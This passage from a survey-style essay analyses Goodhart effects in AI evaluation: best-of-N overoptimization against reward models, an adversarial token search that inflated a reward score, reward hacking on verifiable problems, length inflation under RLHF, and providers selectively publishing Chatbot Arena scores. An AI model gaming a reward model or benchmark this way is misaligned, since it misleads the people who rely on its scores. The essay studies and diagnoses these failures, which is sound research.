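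In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that quality and error are independent and work out two cases. In the first, quality and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high cutoff m, the expected quality of the selected answers is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). As long as quality varies more than the error, this is positive and grows with m. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, it is 0.8m if the two are independent and 0.71m if c = 0.25.

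The fraction can be negative if the error varies more than quality and is strongly negatively correlated with it. But because expected quality is a linear function of the score, selection then lowers expected quality from the first step. Jointly normal quality and error therefore can't explain why quality first rises and then falls.

In their second case, quality is exponentially distributed, and large errors are more common for worse answers, with the error following a power law overall. As the score threshold rises, the expected quality of the answers above it falls toward zero, its minimum, and it falls faster if the error has a lighter tail. If errors above x occur with probability 1/x², answers that score above 10 have an expected quality of about 1/100, but if the probability is 1/x³, it is about 1/1,000. Quality is lower with the lighter tail because an error that large is then plausible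 only for an even worse answer, so tail weight alone is not a safe measure of risk.

### The tails of actual reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They first looked at ordinary samples. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model.

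They then applied the Hill estimator, a standard test for power-law tails. It divides each of the k largest values by the (k+1)th largest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a power law in which values above x occur with probability proportional to 1/x³, the average is close to 1/3 for a wide range of k, so a plot of it against k levels off. A plot that never levels off is no evidence of a power law.

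Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so a further experiment searched for it with an algorithm originally developed for attacks on chatbots, which changed tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. The best string it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, but it was extremely unlikely under Llama, with a log probability of −1,340. If a model produced this string 1 percent of the time, its average reward would rise by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama. Keeping the best answer out of roughly 1.7 million gives about the same KL divergence and would raise the average reward much more.

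The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier and an unsteady Hill plot. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the reward models appear light-tailed. They are cautious about what this implies because they measured the tail of the reward, not of the error, and their search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings.

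If reward models are light-tailed, why did the gold score fall in the experiments of Gao and colleagues? Kwa and colleagues think that the likeliest reason is dependence between error and quality, although they don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones. They give a small example. Quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is zero except for mediocre answers, those with a quality between −1 and 1, for which it is normal with standard deviation 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers, so selection can no longer find the excellent ones. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected quality as 0. It should be 1, because at a very high score the best of the mediocre answers are still the likeliest.)

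### From score ranks to best-of-N

A general way to analyze such cases comes from Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*. They start with a curve, Q(u), which is the average true quality of the answers at percentile u of the scores for a question. For a useful proxy, the curve rises from left to right. The expected quality of the best-of-N answer is then

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

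The weights are those Khalaf and colleagues used to choose N. The formula uses only the ranks of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the scores doesn't change the result. This avoids the problem of units that affects estimates based on the slope of the proxy score.

Suppose an answer's quality equals its percentile by proxy score, except that the top 1 percent of answers are worthless. The expected quality of the highest-scoring of N answers is then V(N) = N/(N+1) · 0.99^(N+1). This is 0.49 for a single random answer, 0.81 for the best of 10, 0.36 for the best of 100, and almost 0 for the best of 1,000. Yet the worthless 1 percent lowers the average quality of all answers by only 0.01, so a test that covers the whole range of scores would barely detect it.

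Gui and colleagues also calculate the effect of adding one more answer. A new answer changes the selection only if it scores higher than the best so far. The chance that the first N answers all fall below percentile u and the new one falls above it is u^N(1 − u), which is largest at u = N/(N + 1). So the effect of going from 100 answers to 101 depends mainly on whether Q is rising or falling near the 99th percentile.

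Let V(N) be the average true quality of the answer that best-of-N selects, and Q the average true quality of answers at each proxy score. V(N) provably has no more turning points than Q. If Q never falls, best-of-N never gets worse as N grows. If Q rises and then falls, V(N) has a single peak, so the first N at which sampling another answer stops helping is the best N overall. A decline in best-of-N performance therefore proves that the highest-scoring answers are worse on average than those somewhat below them, but it doesn't show why.

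When errors are independent and quality is bounded, the shape of the error's tail determines where Q ends up as N grows, much as in the table above. With normal errors, Q rises to the highest possible quality. With Laplace errors, it levels off between the average and the maximum, and with heavy-tailed errors it falls back to the average. If good and bad answers are equally common and the error follows Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, the best N is about 11. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changes this number, because larger errors mostly reduce the gain from best-of-N, and the N beyond which Q stops improving depends on how heavy the tail is.

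In simulations with N up to 512, Gui and colleagues found declines whenever the tails were heavy (6 degrees of freedom or fewer). With 30 degrees of freedom they found none, although the theory predicts one eventually. A higher overall correlation between score and quality delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. For the heaviest tail they tried, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak only from N = 12 to N = 32.

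### Normal noise that makes selection worse than chance

The most important case for diagnosis arises without a heavy tail. Suppose good answers have scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and bad answers have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.4. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero for both kinds, but they vary more for bad answers. If the two kinds are equally common, an answer that scores 2 has a 70 percent chance of being good. At a score of 4 the chance is 48 percent, and at 6 it is 5 percent.

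The logarithm of a normal density contains the term −s²/(2σ²), where s is the score and σ the standard deviation. For large s this term outweighs everything else, including the effect of the good answers' higher mean. Gui and colleagues prove that as N grows, the expected quality of the selected answer approaches whichever quality level has the noisiest scores. If that level is below average, best-of-N eventually does worse than choosing at random.

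In this example, a random answer is good 50 percent of the time. Best-of-N picks a good answer about 67 percent of the time at its peak, around N = 7. That rate falls to 57 percent at N = 100, drops below that of a random pick somewhere past N = 200, and reaches 38 percent at N = 1,000.

Gui and colleagues simulated a version in which quality varies continuously. When the noise was greatest for the worst answers, performance declined by N = 512 in four of six settings, and in the worst of these it ended below random choice. In one of those four settings, the proxy still ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly. More selection always helped when the noise was greatest for the best answers.

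So the argument that normal noise can't make the gold score fall holds only if the noise is equally large at every level of quality. Otherwise, a rise followed by a fall doesn't prove extremal divergence. In this example, the outputs stay within the familiar range, and the relation between proxy score and quality is the same on every draw. The gold score falls because larger samples contain more of the rare bad answers with very high proxy scores.

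Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the bad answers take over. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above its mean. If correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong ones have μ_w and σ_w, the two maxima are equal when

μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n),

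and solving for n gives

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

The formula applies when wrong answers have the lower mean and the larger standard deviation. In the example, the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, so n* = exp(1/0.32), or about 23.

Yano and colleagues describe this as a rough crossover point, not the exact optimum. In the example, the best N was about 7, and bad answers don't win half the time until N is about 240. Most of the gap between the estimated crossover and 240 comes from the approximation for the maximum. The two tails meet 2.5 standard deviations above each mean, and only one normal draw in 161 is that high, while the formula implies one in 23.

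The estimate is more useful for showing that small changes in the gap or the difference in spread have large effects on n*, which depends on the square of the ratio between them. If the company averages four scorers with independent errors, both standard deviations halve, the difference drops to 0.2, and n* rises to about 270,000.

This suggests a way to tell whether noise or extremal divergence caused a decline. If independent remeasurement moves the peak far to the right, noise caused the decline. The company could then keep averaging scorers or stop choosing the answer with the highest score. In the example, a Bayes estimate of quality would select the answer whose score is closest to 2.04, since that answer is the most likely to be good.

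### An audit of 65 pairs

Gui and colleagues then looked for bad tails in real reward models. They used a public dataset with 32 answers per question from four language models released in 2024. The questions cover five areas in which answers can be checked automatically: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, Python programming and following instructions. Pairing each area with each of 13 reward models gave 65 combinations.

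Their statistic, the tail excess, compares the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers to a question with the accuracy of all 32. If 60 percent of all answers are correct but only 50 percent of the top four are, the tail excess is −10 points. It was negative in six of the 65 pairs, all in programming.

Performance clearly rose before it fell in only one of the six, and it peaked at N = 2. In three others, a single random answer was clearly better than any use of the reward model. With one of them, a version of Starling, accuracy fell 16.5 points between N = 1 and N = 32. These reward models were also bad at ranking programs in general, putting the correct program first in 39 to 54 percent of pairs, which is about chance or worse. So the audit found proxies that were poor overall more often than good ones that failed only among their highest-scoring answers.

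Gui and colleagues tested whether a company can tell in advance where to limit N. They split the questions for each pair into two halves, used one half to measure the tail excess and suggest a cap on N, and used the other to check whether the cap helped. Then they swapped the halves and repeated the test. A cap clearly helped in nine of the 130 resulting trials.

They used AUC to measure how well the risk score predicted whether the cap would help. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen trial in which the cap helped had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen trial in which it didn't, so random guessing gives 0.5.

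| Warning sign | Needs labeled answers? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | Yes | 0.983 |
| Ranking accuracy over all answers | Yes | 0.972 |
| Spread of the top scores | No | 0.355 |

The difference between the first two is well within the margin of error, so this experiment gives no reason to abandon ordinary ranking accuracy as a warning sign. With only nine positive cases, it could hardly have shown which is better. The tail excess also helps identify which values of N are at risk, because the top four of 32 answers are roughly those that matter around N = 8. In the six bad pairs, the caps raised accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32. A softer method, which picks at random but favors higher ranks, did just as well.

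These results do not identify the mechanism. The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs and more often had valid syntax and a description of the function. The reward models may have rewarded this polish as a sign of correctness, which would be causal divergence, but Gui and colleagues report only correlations. The tail excess also depended on which language model wrote the programs. For one reward model, it was +13.0 points on answers by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 on answers by Claude 3 Haiku. A company that changes its language model therefore has to repeat the audit even if it keeps its reward model.

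Changing the reward model's input can narrow down the cause. In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them with a reward model called Tulu. Performance showed no clear decline as N increased when Tulu received both the question and the answer, but when it received only the answer, performance peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 6 points.

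The unfamiliar format was at least part of the problem, so the missing question alone does not explain the decline. In the failing version, the answer appeared as if the user had written it. The clear decline disappeared when the words "[Question omitted]" replaced the question in the usual conversation format. The format's role points to extremal divergence, and the best-of-N curve alone would not have revealed this.

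### Doing without labels

Labels are expensive, and for many tasks nobody can be sure which answer is correct, so several methods use only the scores. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) applies the Hill estimator to the rewards to decide how far to trust the top score. If the rewards have a light tail, the method works much like best-of-N, since an outlier is probably a very good answer. If the tail is heavy, the method stays closer to what the language model would ordinarily write. The paper reports better results than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences.

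The low AUC for score spread in the audit does not refute this method, because Gui and colleagues tested a simpler statistic and their data lacked the normalized rewards that Best-of-Tails requires. But no method that uses only scores can determine which answers are in a tail, even if it can show that the tail is heavy or wide. In the example with good and bad answers, half of the scores come from a narrow distribution with mean 1 and half from a wider one with mean 0. If the wider group contained the good answers instead, the collected scores would look exactly the same, but Best-of-N would get worse at first as N grew and later approach perfection.

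A method without labels must assume something about how scores relate to correctness. Yano and colleagues assume that correct answers score higher on average. Their rule fits two normal distributions to a question's scores as they come in and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the lower-mean distribution is wider, sampling stops once the number of answers reaches the estimated n*, but never before 32 answers.

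They tested the assumption on 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89 percent of cases. In 71 percent, wrong answers had both the lower average and the larger variance, the condition under which best-of-N eventually gets worse if the noise is normally distributed. Unequal variance is therefore a serious candidate explanation whenever best-of-N gets worse.

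However, the variance may overstate the danger. For most of the reward models, the scores on two of the three problem sets had a longer tail at the low end than at the high end. Part of the extra variance in wrong answers' scores therefore comes from very low-scoring answers, which best-of-N never selects. A normal distribution fitted to such scores would predict too many wrong answers at the top, and using it to choose N would stop sampling too early.

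With the smallest reward model, average accuracy over all problems kept rising, from 32.6 percent at N = 32 to 37.3 percent at N = 8,192. But on the problems where Yano and colleagues identified reward hacking, accuracy fell from 16.3 percent at N = 256 to 3.7 percent. Early stopping raised that 3.7 percent to 7.9 percent and reduced the number of answers by more than a quarter, but left average accuracy unchanged. Average accuracy can thus keep rising after selection has become harmful on some questions. To find those questions, a company has to plot the curve separately for different kinds of question.

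### Why a clean sample does not certify a larger N

All of these methods measure the tail only as far as the sample reaches. Gui and colleagues prove that this limit is fundamental. If quality lies between 0 and 1 and two proxies have identical quality curves except in the top fraction δ of scores, their best-of-N results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N, which is at most Nδ.

Suppose that one answer in a million is worthless but gets an extremely high score. At N = 1,000, the pool will almost certainly contain no such answer, and such answers lower expected quality by at most 0.001. At N = 1,000,000, there is a 63 percent chance that the pool contains at least one and that a worthless answer is selected. A company that had tested only up to N = 1,000 would have seen a smoothly rising curve, and no statistical method could have predicted the failure from it.

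A sample also cannot rule out a heavy tail beyond its range. If nearly all errors are normal but a tiny share come from a heavy-tailed distribution, the heavy-tailed errors eventually account for nearly all of the highest scores as N grows, and expected quality returns to the average. If they are rarer, this only happens at a larger N. So although scores looked normal in Kwa and colleagues' samples of 16,000 and 30,000, there could still be a heavy tail further out. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting how quickly high scores become rare among poor answers, which can identify the type of tail within the sample, but they still advise never extending a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

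A company can gain confidence in a particular N by sampling far more than N answers. Suppose it plans to use N = 1,000 and wants worthless answers with top scores to be selected at most 1 percent of the time. Fewer than one in 100,000 answers can then be of this kind. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the company would have to draw about 300,000 answers and find no such answer among them, though it would need to check only those with the highest scores.

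Even that would not be enough for reinforcement learning. The string that Kwa and colleagues found by search would never turn up in a sample from Llama, but training can change the model until such outputs become common.

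## Two benchmarks where noise was mistaken for something else

Best-of-N also describes how a research field uses a benchmark. Many teams test their models on the same questions, and later work builds on the models with the highest scores. The field is the optimizer, the benchmark score is the proxy, and the goal is skill at the kind of task the benchmark samples. In two well-documented cases, noise caused much of the disagreement between two measurements of the same models. People tend to suspect overfitting, cheating or a change in the task when such measurements disagree.

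### A second ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" or "throne". A model's score is the share of test photographs it labels correctly. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models against the same test images for almost a decade, so their progress might have held only for those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new test set of 10,000 images. They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and gave human raters the original instructions. They also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark.

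Every model did worse on the new images. The drop was 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − A_old) + (A_old − A_new) + (A_new − new score)

A_old is the accuracy a model would reach on an unlimited supply of images like those in the old test, and A_new is the same for the new test. The first bracket is overfitting to the old test images, the second is distribution shift, and the third is sampling error in the new test. Overfitting is noise-driven if researchers only kept the models that happened to do well on the old test images. It is causal if they trained on those images, because memorized answers raise the score without improving the model's skill.

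Sampling error is too small to explain the drop, since with 10,000 images it is about 1 point either way. Picking the model with the highest score is not enough to explain it either. The best model's score on the old test had a standard error of about 0.2 points, so if 1,000 equally good models had been tested and made independent mistakes, the top score would have been only about 0.6 points too high. But researchers also used the scores to decide what to try next, which can inflate scores more than picking a winner once.

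Recht and colleagues therefore compared models of different ages. If tuning on the same images had caused overfitting, later models, which came from more rounds of tuning, would have lost the most on the new images, and some older models would have overtaken them. But the ranking hardly changed. AlexNet, an early neural network, lost 12.5 points and the best model lost 10.7. Across all models, the new ImageNet score was about 1.11 times the old one minus 20.2 points, so a gain of 10 points on the old test meant a gain of about 11 on the new one. Overfitting would have produced a slope below 1. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, even though more researchers had the resources to tune models on that benchmark.

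The argument has two gaps. Recht and colleagues point out the first, which is that if reusing the test set inflated every model's score by about the same number of points, neither the ranking nor the slope would show it.

The second gap is that a harder test raises the slope by itself. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution, and a network's chance of success depends on its skill minus that difficulty. If the new images are harder by the same amount for every network and no network has overfitted, a drop from 56.5 to 43 percent for AlexNet implies a drop from 82.9 to 73 percent for the best network. The difference between them grows from 26 to 30 points, a slope of about 1.1. The actual difference on the new test was 28 points. The preserved ranking and the slope therefore rule out severe overfitting, but not mild overfitting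 by the best models.

Recht and colleagues concluded that distribution shift caused most of the drop. Their best evidence came from three versions of the new test set, which differed only in how the researchers chose images from the same pool. Raters had looked at grids of photographs and selected those that belonged to a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of raters who selected it. The average for the old test images was 71 percent.

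| How the images were chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Any image selected by at least 70% of raters | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

Accuracy clearly depends on selection frequency. The main results came from the matched version, where selection frequencies agreed with those of the old test set, so selection frequency seemed to be controlled for.

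### Matching on a noisy rating

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching had made the new test harder. Each selection frequency came from only about ten raters, so choosing new images by it also favored images whose frequencies were too high by chance, as best-of-N does.

Suppose raters select clear images 90 percent of the time and doubtful ones 60 percent of the time. Most images in the old test set are clear because its makers had already filtered out bad ones, but most images in the new pool are doubtful. The researchers match old and new images that 8 of 10 raters selected.

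| | Old test set | New pool |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images overall | 80% | 30% |
| Clear images among those with 8 of 10 votes | 87% | 41% |
| Average votes from ten new raters | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Accuracy of a model that gets 80% of clear and 50% of doubtful images right | 76% | 62% |

An image with 8 votes is either a clear one that by chance got slightly fewer votes than expected or a doubtful one that got more. The pool has so many doubtful images that they make up most of the matches. The model therefore loses 14 points even though the ratings match exactly and nobody has overfitted. With 40 raters and a match at 32 votes, it would lose only 7 points.

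Engstrom and colleagues derive a formula for this under simple assumptions about how true selection frequencies vary. With n raters, a share n/(n + c) of the matched images has the intended distribution, and the rest look like a random draw from the pool. The constant c is larger when the images' true selection frequencies differ less. With c = 4 and ten raters, 29 percent of the new test set is in effect unfiltered.

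To test their explanation, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new raters judge each image, with old and new images mixed in the same grids. Recht and colleagues had measured selection rates of 73 percent for the new images and 71 percent for the old ones. With the new raters, the rates were 80.7 percent for the new images and 85.2 percent for the old ones, so the new images went from 2 points ahead to 4.5 points behind. Both rates rose, probably because Engstrom and colleagues screened their raters more strictly, but the screening applied equally to both sets.

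They also found the effect in the original data. When they repeated the matching with five raters per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points. This test is useful in general because a gap caused by noise should widen when noise is added, and discarding ratings adds noise without collecting new data. In another check, they matched on five raters and used the remaining ones to grade the result. The five had rated the chosen images 2 to 3 points too high.

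They estimated how models would have done if the selection frequencies had really matched. Reweighting the new images by the 40-rater frequencies reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Frequencies from 40 raters are still noisy, and correcting for that noise reduced the drop to 4.6 points with one method and 3.6 ± 1.5 with another. By the last estimate, about 70 percent of the original drop came from the matching.

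So the noise that mattered most was in the ratings Recht and colleagues used to select images, not in the benchmark score that the field had optimized. Because they selected for high ratings, they got images that were worse than their ratings. The new images were harder, so "distribution shift" is a fair description of the result, and *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) still reports it as the usual interpretation. But someone who blames the shift will try to make models less sensitive to small changes in photographs, when better ratings would have removed most of the drop.

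The correction also weakened the case against overfitting. The slope fell to 1.01, with a margin of error of 0.09, so the best models no longer had an advantage on the new images. There is still no sign of diminishing returns, but the slope could be as low as 0.92, which would indicate them. Engstrom and colleagues could not determine how much of the remaining 3.6 points came from overfitting and how much from shift. Some of it may also come from the ratings, because the old images had passed two rounds of rating, years apart, and the new ones only one.

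### The same model twice in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the one they prefer. A statistical model turns these votes into a score for each language model, and as with reward models, only the difference between two scores matters. A model that leads another by 17 points wins about 52 percent of the time against it.

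In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from 2 million of these battles. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. In March 2025 they entered the same model twice under different names, without telling the operators. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Singh and colleagues concluded that a provider can gain by entering a model several times and publishing only the best score.

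LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't refute the criticism, because a provider can exploit noise by choosing the best score. The intervals were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 for each score, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The result shows that the order of models only a few points apart meant very little at that number of votes, but it isn't evidence of a fault in the voting.

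Private testing lets a provider make this choice on a larger scale. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. They estimated the benefit by simulation, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena estimated the gain from noise at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

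The operators' figure is plausible. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical variants should score about 14 points too high, or 2.25 standard errors. But fewer votes make the error larger, and with 1,000 votes per variant the same calculation gives 25 points.

Much of the disagreement is about what to count, because the best of many variants can score well for two reasons. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in which the operators criticize the simulation, separates them. The variant may have been lucky, or users may really prefer it, and helping providers find the one users prefer is part of a benchmark's job. Singh and colleagues also tested the second case, using two different versions of a larger model. These scored 1097 and 1059, a gap of more than twice its standard error, so at least part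 of it is probably real.

Duplicates let us separate noise from real differences between variants. Suppose the scores of a provider's variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, while copies of a single variant have a standard deviation of 11. The variance due to real differences is then 400 − 121 = 279, so about 70 percent of the winner's lead over the average variant should remain in a new measurement. One pair of copies is not enough to estimate the noise well. The test takes a few thousand extra votes, but it doesn't require a theory of what users want or a better judge.

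Fresh votes after release can also correct the selection effect for the model that the provider publishes. If the old votes still count, the fresh ones only dilute the effect, although LMArena argues that they make it vanish. An 11-point advantage gained by luck over 3,000 votes is still 6.6 points after 2,000 fresh ones. Scoring the model on fresh votes alone would remove the advantage immediately.

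### What duplicates leave out

Two copies of a model write in the same style and have the same training data, so neither factor can make their scores differ. Other evidence suggests that both factors affect the ranking.

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the leaderboard's operators Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added answer length and formatting to the statistical model to estimate how much each contributes to winning. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Causal divergence would produce this pattern if voters preferred longer answers even when the substance was no better. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data are observational. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better, and the adjustment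 would wrongly discount it. Determining whether length itself wins votes would take an experiment that varies length directly.

Meta's Llama 4 entry comes closer to adversarial divergence, because Meta knew how the arena selects. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The statement doesn't establish that Meta meant to mislead anyone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later adjusted the scores for tone and emoji as well as style, and the entry dropped in rank. The entry apparently exploited the causal weakness, voters' liking for a certain manner.

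Training on arena data is harder to classify. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in the share of arena conversations in their training data. They had GPT-4o compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from arena users. They also ran each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

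| Share of arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues interpret this as a risk of overfitting to the arena. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, not the arena itself. The flat MMLU scores also don't show that the gain is false. Practice with real users' requests could make a model better at such requests without teaching it more facts, and that gain is genuine if the goal is to help those users. The gain could also come from a style that the judge favors, which would be causal Goodhart, or the model may have seen similar prompts before, since 7.3 percent of the arena's prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word the next month. Testing the three versions on prompts from people who don't use the arena, with repeated prompts removed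 and style held fixed, would help distinguish these explanations.

The arena's questions also change, which can cause extremal divergence. The share of prompts in English fell from over 80 percent in April 2023 to nearly 50 percent in January 2025. A model that has left the arena keeps a score based on the old mix. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task. Retiring one model before the mix changed altered the final ranking of all four. They also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while only 47 were officially listed as retired.

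### How the arena changed its rules

LMArena's operators rejected the charge of favoritism. They said that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows and that they had published their rules on unreleased models in March 2024. According to The Decoder, they also said that if private testing helps models fit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

They nevertheless changed several rules, mostly to deal with noise or with shifts in the mix of battles. In July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, they tightened their filter for repeated prompts, which now removes about 10 percent of votes. They also revised the weighting that corrects for some models appearing in more battles than others. Under a policy issued in September, LMArena (2025) labels a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive after its release,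 and promises to publish a list of retired models. The policy requires remeasurement but doesn't specify how many votes are enough or whether the earlier ones still count. In July 2026, the arena did leave out earlier votes when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards, using only votes cast since the start of that month.

Arena's current policy (2026), dated April 30, adds a rule against the Llama 4 problem. If a provider has a model scored shortly before release, it must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. But providers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a strict limit on variants, for example three at a time. Without these rules, outsiders can't tell how many attempts a published score was chosen from, so they can't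 estimate how much of it is due to luck.

In October 2025 the arena also began to delete the rare battles in which a model was accidentally paired with itself. These battles don't help rank models, but they provide duplicates without extra data collection. Each side of the screen should win equally often, so a lopsided result would reveal a bias toward one side. In May 2026 the arena reported a bias toward the left-hand answer in one type of battle and began to correct for it.

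### Contamination, shift and noise in 2026

Research on aging benchmarks now focuses on contamination, where a model's training data included the test or something close to it. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact copies, reworded copies, and other examples from the same source as the test. Training on arena conversations and testing on ArenaHard would count as the third kind. Exact copies are a clear causal route to a higher score, but training on examples from the same source can also teach the skill being tested.

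The usual approach is to look for signs that a model has seen a test. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried three such methods on 25 models. One raised false alarms when the suspect examples and the comparison examples came from different distributions, so it flagged shift as contamination. Another needed more examples than a benchmark contains, and the third gave signals too coarse to show whether a model had seen a particular test. These methods therefore can't yet identify the mechanism when scores fall on a replacement benchmark.

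Divyansh Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measures the effect of contamination by deliberately exposing models to what they need to answer the test. He wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers, where the right answer depends on a private fact that nobody could work out. He then trained two copies of a model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks. Each task can then be compared between the copy that saw its fact and the copy that didn't, which cancels out differences in difficulty. Across two models and two programming languages, exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from a chance level of 25 percent. Rewording the tasks hardly reduced the effect, and a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points remained after he changed their structure. A replacement benchmark that only rephrases old questions may therefore inherit their contamination.

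This method works like the duplicate entries, but with one deliberate difference added. It cleanly measures the effect of exposure on invented tasks, but it can't show how much exposure raised an existing model's score on an existing test. The effect may also be quite different on ordinary questions, which a model can often answer without help.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) isolates real shift in a similar way, by comparing a model trained on older prompts with one trained on prompts from the same period as the test. If the new prompts were just harder, both models would do worse. The older model lost more often as the gap in time grew, which points to shift. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) describes standard tools for dealing with noise, such as confidence intervals and resampling. It lists contamination and saturation (when the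 best models all score near the top) as the main reasons benchmarks decline.

The 2026 papers include a separate test for each mechanism, but none of them divides the drop on a single replaced benchmark among noise, contamination and shift. The ImageNet studies still come closest, though they could not separate the causes of the last 3.6 points.

Separating them would have required preparation when the benchmarks were built. Recht and colleagues describe a procedure in which a benchmark's makers collect twice as many questions as they need, split them at random and hide one half for years. If a model then scores higher on the public half than on the hidden half by more than sampling error, the difference is due to overfitting or contamination. Any further drop on newly collected questions is due to shift, provided that the new questions match the old ones on careful ratings. Recht and colleagues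 knew of no such hidden half for ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Keeping one secret would be harder today, because a company that runs its model on its own servers receives the questions the first time anyone tests the model on them. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* mentions a possible way around this, a cryptographic method for testing a model on questions that stay encrypted.

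## Length bias in reward models and the test by intervention

Chatbot Arena's operators could adjust for answer length only after people had voted, so they could not tell whether length itself wins votes. Anyone who has a reward model can easily test this for the model's scores by changing an answer and scoring it again. Length is the suspect attribute that researchers have studied the longest, so they have results for old and new reward models and for several remedies.

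### Training that mostly made answers longer

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning on three kinds of task. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on general questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions and from 59 to 94 in conversation.

To measure how much of the rise in reward came with longer answers, the researchers grouped answers from before and after training into 20-token length bands and compared scores within each band. Gains within bands made up only 2.0 percent of the total gain on general questions, 27.2 percent in conversation and 53.4 percent on technical questions. The rest came from answers moving into longer bands. On general questions, few bands contained answers from both models, but the within-band share was still only 15.1 percent in a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept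 answers shorter.

They then dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. AI judges compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's, so a 50 percent win rate would mean no improvement.

| Win rate against the starting model | General questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
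| Trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

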